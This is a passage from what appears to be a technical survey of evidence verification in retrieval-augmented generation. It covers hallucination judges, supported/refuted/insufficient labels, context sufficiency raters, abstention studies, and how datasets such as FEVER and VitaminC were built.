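Valjakka and colleagues measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on this choice. They had three small models answer 300 questions from three public datasets. A human annotator, who could consult outside sources, found 499 of the 900 answers factually correct and 401 incorrect. Seven language models then judged the same answers against the datasets' short reference answers.

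Each judge was tested with several prompts. Under one, it had to check, in effect, whether the reference supported everything in the answer. Under another, it was to object only to contradictions and false specific claims. These criteria give different verdicts when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks. If the reference is "Canberra" and the answer is "Canberra, which lies between Sydney and Melbourne", the answer fails the first criterion because the reference doesn't support the location. It passes the second because nothing in it is wrong.

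These are the errors of four of the judges, added up over the three answering models:

| Judge | Correct answers flagged: support prompt | Correct answers flagged: contradiction prompt | Incorrect answers missed: support prompt | Incorrect answers missed: contradiction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
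| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

Under the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers as hallucinated. Under the contradiction prompt it flagged only 15%, but it also missed 43 more incorrect answers. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less between prompts, apparently because it already applied the support prompt leniently. So a builder can't assume that two capable judges apply the same standard for "hallucinated". Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, was too lenient and missed 260 of the 401 incorrect answers.

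An older kind of verifier, trained on natural language inference to test whether the reference entails the answer, flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers. A reference of a few words entails very little, so even correct answers usually failed this test.

These effects would probably be smaller in RAG, because retrieved passages contain much more than a short reference answer and so omit fewer true details. Valjakka and colleagues also accept that support from the source is often the right criterion in RAG. By that criterion, many of the 381 "false alarms" would be correct verdicts, though it would be wrong to report them as a rate of false answers.

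### Correcting claims that were not wrong

Mistaking missing evidence for contradiction does more damage when the system acts on the mistake. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, studied a system that rewrites refuted claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, then checked each claim against five passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims up to three times.

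The researchers ran this repeatedly with different search settings and audited all 606 "refuted" labels from the first round of checking:

| What the audit found | Labels |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guideline | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source, and the guideline did not directly contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

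In the group of 50, the verifier had treated missing evidence as refutation, even though it had a separate label for claims it couldn't verify. GPT-5.4, a better model given the same passages as a second judge, changed 27 of the 50 to unverifiable but repeated the mistake on 21, labeling them refuted.

Many of the 606 labels were for repeats of the same claim, and the group of 50 contained only 18 distinct claims. Rewriting made none of these false, but it weakened 11 of them until the verifier no longer flagged them, so the patient loses some sound medical information. Rewriting did more harm to the 75 distinct claims that had agreed with the guideline all along, making 15 of them false. Corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors among the refuted claims left in final answers.

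The system was still useful, since only 32 of its 1,920 final answers contained a genuine error of this kind. It would probably have done more harm with two labels. When a question described a particular patient, the system automatically labelled claims about that patient unverifiable, because no guideline could confirm them. A single "unsupported" label would have sent those claims to be rewritten too.

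### Contradictions in legal answers

A Refuted label is of limited use if the verifier can't apply it. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, tested RefChecker, a widely used claim checker, on answers about the English text of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the French text of Luxembourg's civil code. A legal expert had labelled every claim against the source text.

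The numbers of flagged claims and the merged scores in the table below follow from the precision and recall that Das and colleagues report.

| | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 453 | 385 |
| Contradicted, according to the expert | 7 | 24 |
| Flagged as contradicted by RefChecker | 38 | 33 |
| Flagged correctly | 1 | 8 |
| F1 for contradicted claims | 4.4% | 28.1% |
| F1 for "unsupported", if the labels are merged | about 67% | about 65% |

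The 4.4% is a very rough measurement because there were only seven contradicted claims. If RefChecker had found one more of them, the figure would have roughly doubled. The false alarms are better evidence because there were many more chances to make them. RefChecker wrongly flagged 37 of the other 446 GDPR claims as contradicted. A report based on its labels would put the contradiction rate at 8.4%, compared with the expert's 1.5%.

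RefChecker used a 2023 version of GPT-4 for this, so current models may do much better. There was also only one expert, so nobody knows how often a second lawyer would have agreed about those seven claims.

Three labels seem better for testing a verifier, whatever it returns to the rest of the system. The merged score of 67% does not show that the checker missed six of the seven GDPR claims that contradicted the law, and a lawyer would presumably want to know about those first. Someone who favours two labels could still argue that the third added mostly noise, since the checker was tolerable at finding unsupported claims but close to useless at finding contradictions.

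### The case for two labels

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced one of the best-known two-label verifiers, which reads a claim with a document and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Its largest version at the time had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. Part of its training data came with the three labels of natural language inference, and the researchers relabelled both "contradiction" and "neutral" as unsupported. They explain in a footnote that contradictions were rare in their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact.

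Later work has mostly kept to two labels. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on data from the same benchmark and also reports that refutations are rare in claim verification. *InFi-Check* (2026) lists three more two-label verifiers, including ClearCheck. Two-label verifiers can perform well. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports results on 11 datasets, with MiniCheck averaging 85.8, ahead of GPT-4o (83.7) and o1 (84.4) and slightly behind o3-mini (87.0). Newer general models have since replaced those three, but a small verifier with similar scores was good value.

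Rarity is a fair reason to leave a label out of training, because a model can't learn much from a handful of examples. But how rare a label is depends on the questions. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, hallucinated claims outnumbered unverifiable ones by more than two to one, partly because one of its datasets consists of questions designed to provoke false answers. Contradictions can also be serious even when they are rare, since one wrong dose in an answer can matter more than 50 unsupported remarks about a drug's history.

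A better argument is that many systems would treat Insufficient and Refuted the same way. If a system can only answer or abstain, it should abstain in both cases, so a verifier that confuses the two does no harm. Using only two labels also avoids some disputes between annotators, such as whether evidence that a film is science fiction refutes the claim that it is a horror film or just fails to support it.

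Two labels are therefore enough to block unsupported answers or to mark sentences for an editor to check. Anyone who reports how often a system is wrong needs the third label, as does any system that will search again or correct itself. The third label also helps users whose questions are based on a false premise, because "the documents give a different date" is a much more helpful reply than "the documents do not give a date".

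One compromise is to run a cheap two-label verifier on every claim and give the unsupported ones to a stronger model, which looks for contradictions. This would cost less than running the stronger model on everything, but it could miss conflicts between sources. MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one document supports it:

verdict(*c*) = maxⱼ *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

Here *M* is 1 if document *D*ⱼ supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one passage gives 1998 as the year Mira founded Acme and another gives 2001. The claim that she founded it in 1998 scores 1 and passes, so it never goes to the stronger model.

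It makes sense for human annotators to record all three labels, whichever verifier a builder chooses. The builder can merge Insufficient and Refuted later, as MiniCheck did with its training data, but separating them again requires rechecking the evidence for every unsupported claim.

### When silence is evidence

Missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim. If a complete register of Acme's directors doesn't include Mira, she isn't a director. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the records don't list as false. It works for complete records, such as an airline's passenger list, but not for a newspaper archive.

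How much silence counts depends on how likely the evidence would be to mention the fact if it were true. Call that probability *d*, and let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before anyone looks. If the evidence would never state the fact falsely, then after finding nothing the probability is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it were true, a register would include the name 99% of the time, so the name's absence lowers the probability to about 1%. A set of news articles would mention the fact 10% of the time, so its absence from them lowers the probability only to about 47%.

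In RAG, *d* also depends on the search. Suppose the same register is in the index, but the retriever finds the right page only 80% of the time. Then *d* is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, and the claim is still 17% likely to be true. A long list may also be split across several passages, with only one retrieved. An omission should count as refutation only if there is good reason to think that the list is complete for the date in question, that all of it was retrieved, and that the person isn't on it under another name. A passage containing "Acme has three directors", followed by three other names, is enough to establish most of this.

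Whether missing evidence refutes a claim also depends on whether the claim is about the world or about a document. The medical claims that Masimov and colleagues traced to other sources were correct although the guideline didn't contain them. If one of those claims had been "the guideline recommends this treatment", the lack of that recommendation in the guideline would have refuted it. The full text of the GDPR can likewise refute a claim that the GDPR obliges companies to publish their privacy budgets, because an obligation that appears nowhere in the regulation isn't part of it. The systems tested by Das and colleagues retrieved ten passages from the regulation. Ten passages can't show that the obligation is missing from the whole text, so the claim is Insufficient if they are the only evidence.

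## Judging whether the passages are enough before an answer exists

Every verifier described so far needs a claim to check, so the system has to write an answer first. If the passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, that work is wasted. A check that uses only the question and the passages can run before the answer is written and avoid this. Joren and colleagues proposed the best-known check of this kind.

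### A test with no answer to check

Under the definition given earlier, a context (the retrieved passages taken together) is sufficient if it makes some answer plausible. A plausible answer must at least be of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. An entailment test instead checks whether the context establishes a particular answer. A context that entails an answer is always sufficient, but a sufficient context might not entail the answer being tested.

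*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later summary of the work by two members of the group, gives an example. The question is which laboratory housed room 404, the supposed source of the "Page Not Found" error code. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one about the usual causes of 404 errors, such as mistyped addresses and deleted pages, is on topic but insufficient. The story about the room is a popular myth. If the reference answer were "none, because the code doesn't come from a room", the CERN passage would fail the entailment test but still be sufficient.

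The test therefore does not protect against incorrect documents. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and counted abstention as the only right response. Joren and colleagues' test would pass the same passage because it still contains an answer, and catching the error requires knowledge from outside the passage.

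### Missing links and ambiguous names

Joren and colleagues add rules for three difficult cases. The first is multi-hop questions, where the reader may have to combine several facts but must not supply a missing one. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

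Sometimes the question is ambiguous, as when someone asks "What sport does Mia play?" and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient because it has an answer whichever Mia the user means. But the claim "Mia plays basketball" would be Insufficient under the rule for ambiguous names given earlier, since nothing shows that the question is about the Mia from New York. A system that accepts this context should give both answers or ask the user which Mia they mean.

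The context can be ambiguous too. To be sufficient, it must make the reader almost certain of the answer, but it doesn't have to prove it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France.

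These rules are stricter than the definition. France is surely a plausible answer for someone who lives in Paris, so the first version would pass if the definition were read literally. Joren and colleagues also count inconclusive and contradictory contexts as insufficient, although a context with two conflicting dates contains two plausible answers. In practice they require the context to give a definite answer, and annotators would do better with that wording.

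### How accurately a model can apply the test

To find out whether a model could apply these rules, Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-context pairs without reference answers. They deliberately made the cases difficult, so an insufficient context often names the person or thing in the question. They then compared the labels from several automatic raters with the human labels.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model from 2024, performed best. It was prompted to break the question into steps, including any hidden assumptions or arithmetic, and to work through them before giving a label. The prompt also included one worked example, a question about the year the publisher of a Roald Dahl booklet on railway safety ceased to exist. The context in the example names the publisher, the British Railways Board, and gives its dates as 1963 to 2001.

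The error counts in this table follow from the precision and recall that Joren and colleagues report.

| Rater | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Insufficient contexts accepted | Sufficient contexts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 7 | 8 |
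| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter rating model | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 10 | 4 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Search for the reference answer's words | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | 7 | 15 |

The entailment model's precision is only trivially higher than Gemini's. They differ mainly in recall, since the entailment model rejected 17 sufficient contexts and Gemini rejected four. An entailment test should reject some of these, because a context can answer the question without giving the reference answer. TRUE-NLI is also a smaller, older model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the test from that of the model.

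With only 115 cases, 93% is a rough figure. Gemini's true accuracy on questions like these could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

### What models did with too little evidence

Joren and colleagues next used the Gemini rater to sort 1,452 questions by whether their contexts were sufficient. The questions came from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which contain mainly multi-hop questions. The context was sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions, for which people had selected the web pages, but for fewer than half of the others.

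Retrieval made the models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without retrieved passages to 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident.

When models abstained less, they often gave wrong answers instead. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% of those with insufficient context. The difference probably overstates the harm done by the passages, because the second figure covers only questions on which retrieval had failed, and those may be harder.

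Retrieval can also make models refuse questions they could have answered. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?* (2025) reports this effect when every passage is irrelevant. Perhaps obviously off-topic passages make it clear that the search has failed, while passages on the right topic look like the basis for an answer.

Joren and colleagues think that the large models still got 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context right mainly because they already knew many of the answers from training. The researchers also found other reasons:

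- Some questions have only two possible answers, so a guess is often right.
- The context can supply part of a chain that the model completes from memory. One question concerns the role that an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television comedy. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles.
- An ambiguous question may have several possible answers, and the model guesses which one the dataset wants.
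- The rater can be wrong about the context, or the model that grades the answers can be wrong about the answer.

The last of these may matter more than the rater's 93% accuracy suggests. On the 52 contexts that people had labelled insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered correctly only 9.6% of the time, and GPT-4o 23.1%. Those were different questions, chosen because they depend on the context, so the gap has more than one possible cause. But Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ran the same rating prompt on GPT-4o with MuSiQue questions, and its ratings were correct only 64.9% of the time. If the Gemini rater was nearly as unreliable on MuSiQue, some of the "insufficient" contexts there did contain the answer.

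A system that abstains whenever the rater marks a context insufficient will lose many correct answers. The rater marked about 277 of the 500 MuSiQue contexts insufficient, but GPT-4o answered about 170 of those questions correctly. It also answered about 186 of the other 223 correctly, so abstaining on all 277 would cut its correct answers from about 356 to about 186.

Whether that is a loss depends on what the system is for. If it is meant to give answers that users can check against the documents, it should withhold unsupported answers, even true ones. Joren and colleagues wanted as many correct answers as possible, so they looked for a more selective rule for withholding answers.

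### Adding the model's confidence

Their rule combines the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the two into one probability. Written so that a higher value is better, it has this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bs* + *wc*))

Here *s* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, and *c* is the model's confidence. The researchers fit *a*, *b* and *w* to examples whose correct answers they know. The system answers when *p* is above a threshold. The builder can raise this threshold for medical questions, for example, and lower it where mistakes matter less. The system can still answer with an insufficient context if the model is confident enough.

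The sufficiency label came from FLAMe, which is cheaper to run than Gemini. For open models, the researchers measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether each was correct. That would have cost too much with commercial models, so they asked those for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. Both measures require the model to answer first, so this method doesn't save the work of generating an answer, as an early check can.

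Adding the label improved accuracy on the questions the system answered, compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, Gemma gained more than ten percentage points when it answered only its highest-scoring questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than five points when it answered about 70% of questions. On MuSiQue, Gemma gained nothing, and the label's weight in the regression was zero. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, and its confidence alone predicted most of its errors.

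Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, to abstain. They used 2,000 MuSiQue examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 whose contexts were insufficient. The trained model abstained on 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A model trained on the unaltered answers never abstained, so the 400 changed answers had some effect, but it was far too small.

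### What newer tests found

All of these models are now out of date. Work from 2026 repeats parts of the study, mostly with other small models.

Chen and colleagues ran the original rating prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model released in 2026. They gave it pairs of contexts, or pairs of questions, that differed in whether the evidence was sufficient, and measured how often it rated the sufficient side higher, counting a tie as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784 over six datasets. The prompt produces only yes or no, and both sides received the same label in 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. A rater that tied on 40% of pairs and was right on all the others would score only 0.80, so GPT-6 Luna's average doesn't mean that raters have got worse since 2024.

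Chen and colleagues' own scorer, RINSE, averaged 0.837 with much smaller models. It adds up three scores: whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state resembles the state it enters when the evidence is sufficient. RINSE is fast, taking about 37 milliseconds per question. When Chen and colleagues placed it in front of 12 open models already instructed to abstain, the share of questions the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. About 80% of the unsupported answers still got past RINSE.

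Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) also found that a model can be right on insufficient context, though at a lower rate. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, they tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions from conversations. It was right 23–30% of the time when a judge found the passages insufficient, and 62–67% when the judge found them sufficient. The conversation history included the correct answers to earlier questions, which may have helped the model. The judge saw the reference answer, so its task was closer to an entailment test.

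Kochergin and Konovalov also show that a context can contain the answer without containing a passage labeled as relevant. Datasets usually label the passages that answer each question, and researchers often treat a context as insufficient if it contains none of them. Yet 28% of such contexts contained the answer with the weakest retriever, and 72% did with the strongest. For a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose, the retriever returned a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with glucose, but the dataset had labeled that passage irrelevant. A better retriever finds more of these mislabeled passages, so the labels become a less reliable way to judge sufficiency.

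A single label for the whole question can also hide the fact that the passages answer part of it. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote three-part questions and supplied reference material for one, two or all three parts. If a student asks about degree requirements, English scores and grades, and the material covers only the first two, the test from Joren and colleagues gives "insufficient". A useful system would answer the first two parts and decline the third.

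Without an instruction to keep to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did so for 90%. Adding a sentence that told them to answer only from the material and point out any gap reduced this to 0% and 6%. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, according to the material, most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but the answer was "the score needed is 6.5". A stronger judge found such additions in 17% of the covered parts of Claude's answers, compared with 2% for the first judge.

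These results look much better than those of the 12 models that Chen and colleagues told to abstain, even though some of those models were about the same size as the Llama model. Mohammadi's 30 cases used short texts written for the test, and their gaps were probably easier to notice than gaps in retrieved passages. An instruction to keep to the material is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but a builder shouldn't rely on it alone.

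### Whether sufficiency depends on the model

Chen and colleagues argue that sufficiency depends on the question and the passages, not on which model reads them. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) instead measure sufficiency by the probability that a particular model answers correctly from the evidence it has, so the same passages can be enough for one model but not for another.

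They estimated this probability by sampling ten answers for each question and set of evidence, then trained the model to predict it before answering. The training data included the same question with different amounts and kinds of evidence. One medical case was a newborn with a blocked bowel. The model reached the right diagnosis in two of ten attempts from the history alone, but before training it gave a 96% probability that it had enough information. It was right every time with the biopsy, which settles the diagnosis. After training, its confidence was 50% with the history alone and 97% with the history, X-ray and biopsy.

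Partial chains of evidence caused similar overconfidence. On MuSiQue questions that need three linked facts, the untrained model's average confidence was 0.71 when it had only the first two, but it was right 6% of the time. Training lowered its average confidence to 0.16. Having two of the three facts had apparently raised the untrained model's confidence, although the questions were almost impossible to answer without the third.

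The objection to this approach is that a model can score well by recalling the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with NeoQA, a dataset of questions about invented news events that no model could remember. Four methods that judge evidence by looking at a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely above chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. Li and colleagues' method wasn't among the four. Training on varied evidence may make it less dependent on memory, but they define a question that a model can answer from memory as needing no evidence.

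The chance that this model will be right is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, but it is the wrong measure of whether the documents support that answer, because a correct guess would count as evidence of support. Evidence verification has to judge whether the documents support the answer, so the definition from Joren and colleagues suits it better.

### Naming the missing fact

A bare yes or no doesn't tell anyone why a context is insufficient. Jain and Garimella's method makes a model say what is missing, and then checks whether it really is:

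1. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, reads the question and context five times and describes any missing information. Its answers vary because the researchers add some randomness.
2. A second program turns each description into a vector and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others.
3. GPT-4o looks for the supposedly missing information in the context. If it finds it, the context is sufficient. Otherwise the context is insufficient.

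Asking only once would be unreliable because runs can disagree. In one example, the question is how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour, and the context says their 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million because of the tour. One run treated that figure as the answer. Another run's output included the reasonable objection that the total might include other income, although the dataset labels the context "sufficient".

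Jain and Garimella compared this with the prompt from Joren and colleagues, run on GPT-4o, and with a method that tries to answer the question and reports when it can't. They first removed the questions that GPT-4o could answer without context, more than half of those in HotpotQA. The figures are accuracies.

| Dataset | Ask whether the context is sufficient | Try to answer | Name the gap, then check | The same, with a strict check |
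|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% | Not reported |
| MuSiQue, answerable questions | 64.9% | 67.0% | 71.9% | Not reported |
| MuSiQue, full set | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | Not reported |
| Questions about BBC articles | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% | Not reported |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 59.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% | Not reported |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

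Stating what information was missing hardly helped on HotpotQA, where most questions ask for a specific fact. It helped much more on the BBC and Reddit questions, many of which require inference.

Gaps in the context are easier to spot for factual questions than for questions that ask for an explanation, because a factual question shows what the context must contain. To answer "Who directed the movie that won Best Picture in 1994?", a reader needs the film and its director, and can look for each. "Why did the peace negotiations fail according to the diplomatic sources?" doesn't show which facts are needed. The context may contain a dozen relevant facts, and the reader still has to judge whether they explain the failure.

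On such questions, models sometimes judge sufficient context to be insufficient, and sometimes the reverse. In one case, a model was asked the purpose of a scheme that lets local authorities keep part of their business rates, a local tax. It answered that the information was missing, although the context described what the scheme does, which is also its purpose. In another, the question was whether Hilton would expand its NoMad hotels abroad as quickly as two of its other brands. The context covered little more than Hilton's purchase of NoMad, but the method that tries to answer replied "yes". Jain and Garimella's method listed what was missing, including Hilton's plans for NoMad and how quickly the other two brands had grown. Such a list can also guide another search, as in a Google system that Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise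 Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*.

The poor results on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval came from the last step. GPT-4o's instructions allowed reasonable inferences, but those datasets require the answer to be stated outright. When Jain and Garimella told it to accept only explicit matches, accuracy on FaithEval rose by almost 33 points. They chose the stricter instructions after seeing the errors, and they don't report how those instructions affect results on the other datasets, where inference is often necessary.

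Some of the "errors" are disagreements about which test to apply. One FaithEval question asks for something teachers are at high risk for. FaithEval deleted the sentence about burnout and labelled the context insufficient because it no longer supported the original answer. But occupational stress is also a plausible answer, and the remaining text still described it as a hazard of teaching. The label follows the entailment test, while GPT-4o's verdict of "sufficient" fits the definition from Joren and colleagues.

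In another example, the question is who owns the rail lines in Victoria, Australia, but the context lists only the companies that run the trains. GPT-4o inferred that these companies own the lines. The deleted sentence had described the lines as government-owned, so here the stricter check would have prevented a false answer.

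## Building examples of supporting, refuting and insufficient evidence

FaithEval made its insufficient contexts by deleting a sentence, and most datasets for training or testing verifiers rely on similar edits. A training set needs thousands of examples, each with a claim, evidence and a label. Writing them all from scratch would be slow, so researchers usually start with text that supports a claim and change either the claim or the text. These changes tend to leave traces, such as a telltale phrase or an off-topic passage, and a model can learn to spot them instead of judging the evidence.

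### FEVER: altering the claim

To build FEVER, Thorne and colleagues showed annotators a sentence from the introduction to a popular Wikipedia page and asked them to write claims about the page's subject, each stating a single fact. The annotators also saw the opening sentences of linked pages, which let them write harder claims. For example, an annotator could combine a sentence listing India's neighbours with the opening of the page on China to write the claim that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

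The annotators then altered each claim in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK".

| Change | Altered claim |
|---|---|
| Rephrase it | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom |
| Negate it | Obama has never been to the UK before |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner |
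| Make it more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London |
| Make it more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU |

The way a claim was changed doesn't always determine its label. Evidence that Obama toured the UK refutes the claim that he didn't, but it doesn't show whether he also visited France. Annotators therefore labelled the claims in a separate task, knowing which page each claim came from but not which sentence. They searched for evidence, recorded the sentences that settled the claim and chose a label, usually within two or three minutes.

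Five people labelled a sample of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples and found 91.2% correct. Four had the wrong label. More often, the label was right but too little evidence was recorded for it. This is a problem for training a verifier, because insufficient evidence is treated as sufficient.

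### Supplying evidence for "not enough information"

FEVER's annotators had no evidence to record when they labelled a claim NotEnoughInfo, so the training set contains 35,639 such claims without passages. Because a verifier needs passages as input, whoever trains it must choose some for these claims.

Thorne and colleagues tried two methods. One paired each of these claims with a random sentence from Wikipedia, and the other paired it with a sentence from the page that their search program ranked closest to the claim. They trained the same kind of model on each version and tested it first with evidence that people had selected, then as part of a full system that had to find its own evidence.

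| Source of the "insufficient" passages | Selected evidence | Full system, label only | Full system, label and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |
| Nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |

Training on random sentences gave the better result in the first test but the worse one in the full system. A random sentence is nearly always off topic, so a model can learn that "insufficient" means "off topic". A real search returns passages on the right topic, and the model trained on random sentences often labelled these Supported or Refuted even when they were insufficient to decide the claim. The difference is largest in the last column because that score counted a Supported or Refuted verdict only if the system had also found the right evidence, but required no evidence for NotEnoughInfo.

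Sentences from the nearest page are more like the evidence a verifier will see in use, though nobody checked that they were insufficient. An empty passage is the worst choice. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), models trained only on a "no evidence" marker recognised none of the related but insufficient passages as insufficient.

### Guessing the label from the claim

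A separate problem with FEVER is that many of its claims can be labelled correctly without evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT on the claims alone, and it chose the right label 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and a leading system that also read the evidence scored 69.7%.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated the test with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. With the NotEnoughInfo claims left out, it scored 79.1% and 92.2%. RoBERTa clearly does use the evidence, but it can get much of its score without it.

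To find out what gave the labels away, Schuster and colleagues looked for two-word phrases that were both common and strongly tied to one label. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*, they calculated

LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) · log( p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) )

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. Multiplying by p(*w*, *l*), which is how often the phrase and label occur together, keeps rare phrases from topping the list. For Refuted, the top phrase was "did not". Refuted claims contained 83% of its occurrences in the training set and 90% in the development set, which researchers use for testing. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" were similar.

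These phrases come from the way annotators negated claims. Thorne and colleagues noticed in trials that most annotators struggled to do more than add "not", so they changed the interface to highlight claims containing the word. Some annotators may have switched to "failed to" instead. World knowledge explains less of the result. A simpler model given only the claims scored 57.3% when it started with word vectors learned from other text and 54.1% when it started with random ones.

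Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which neither the claim nor the evidence could give the label away. For each original pair, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence stating a contrary fact, and combined them in all four ways:

| | Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence calls him English** | Supported | Refuted |
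| **Evidence calls him American** | Refuted | Supported |

In the new claim-evidence pairs, each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, and so does each piece of evidence. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Two other models also scored below 60% on the new pairs.

To weaken the pattern in the training data, the researchers gave more weight to examples that broke it, such as supported claims containing "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs by only 3.3 points and lowered it on FEVER by 1.6. They thought a symmetric set large enough for training would cost too much to write by hand.

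### VitaminC: changing a fact in the evidence

Wikipedia's editors have already written many pairs of nearly identical sentences that disagree, because the page history keeps both versions when they update or correct a fact. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, turned such edits into a dataset called VitaminC. They collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to select roughly 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to involve a change of fact. Annotators confirmed about 107,000 of them.

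One edit changed the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The claim "There have been more than 400 confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany" is refuted by the old sentence and supported by the new one. Where possible, annotators also wrote a second claim with the labels reversed, which here could be that there were fewer than 400 cases. The instructions discouraged them from copying figures and phrases, so that a verifier couldn't do well by accepting any claim that shares enough words with the evidence.

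Some edits only add or remove a fact. The version without the fact neither supports nor refutes a claim about it, so the label is "not enough information". About a fifth of the 325,724 claim-evidence pairs made from real edits have this label. These pairs are much harder to classify than FEVER's, which use random sentences as evidence, because the version without the fact covers the same subject as the version with it, often in nearly the same words.

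Real edits mostly concern facts that change. About half of the claims are about quantities, and about 15% are about COVID-19. To add variety, annotators also rewrote evidence from FEVER to reverse the label of an existing claim. This added 163,180 pairs about birthplaces, occupations and similar facts, all labeled Supported or Refuted.

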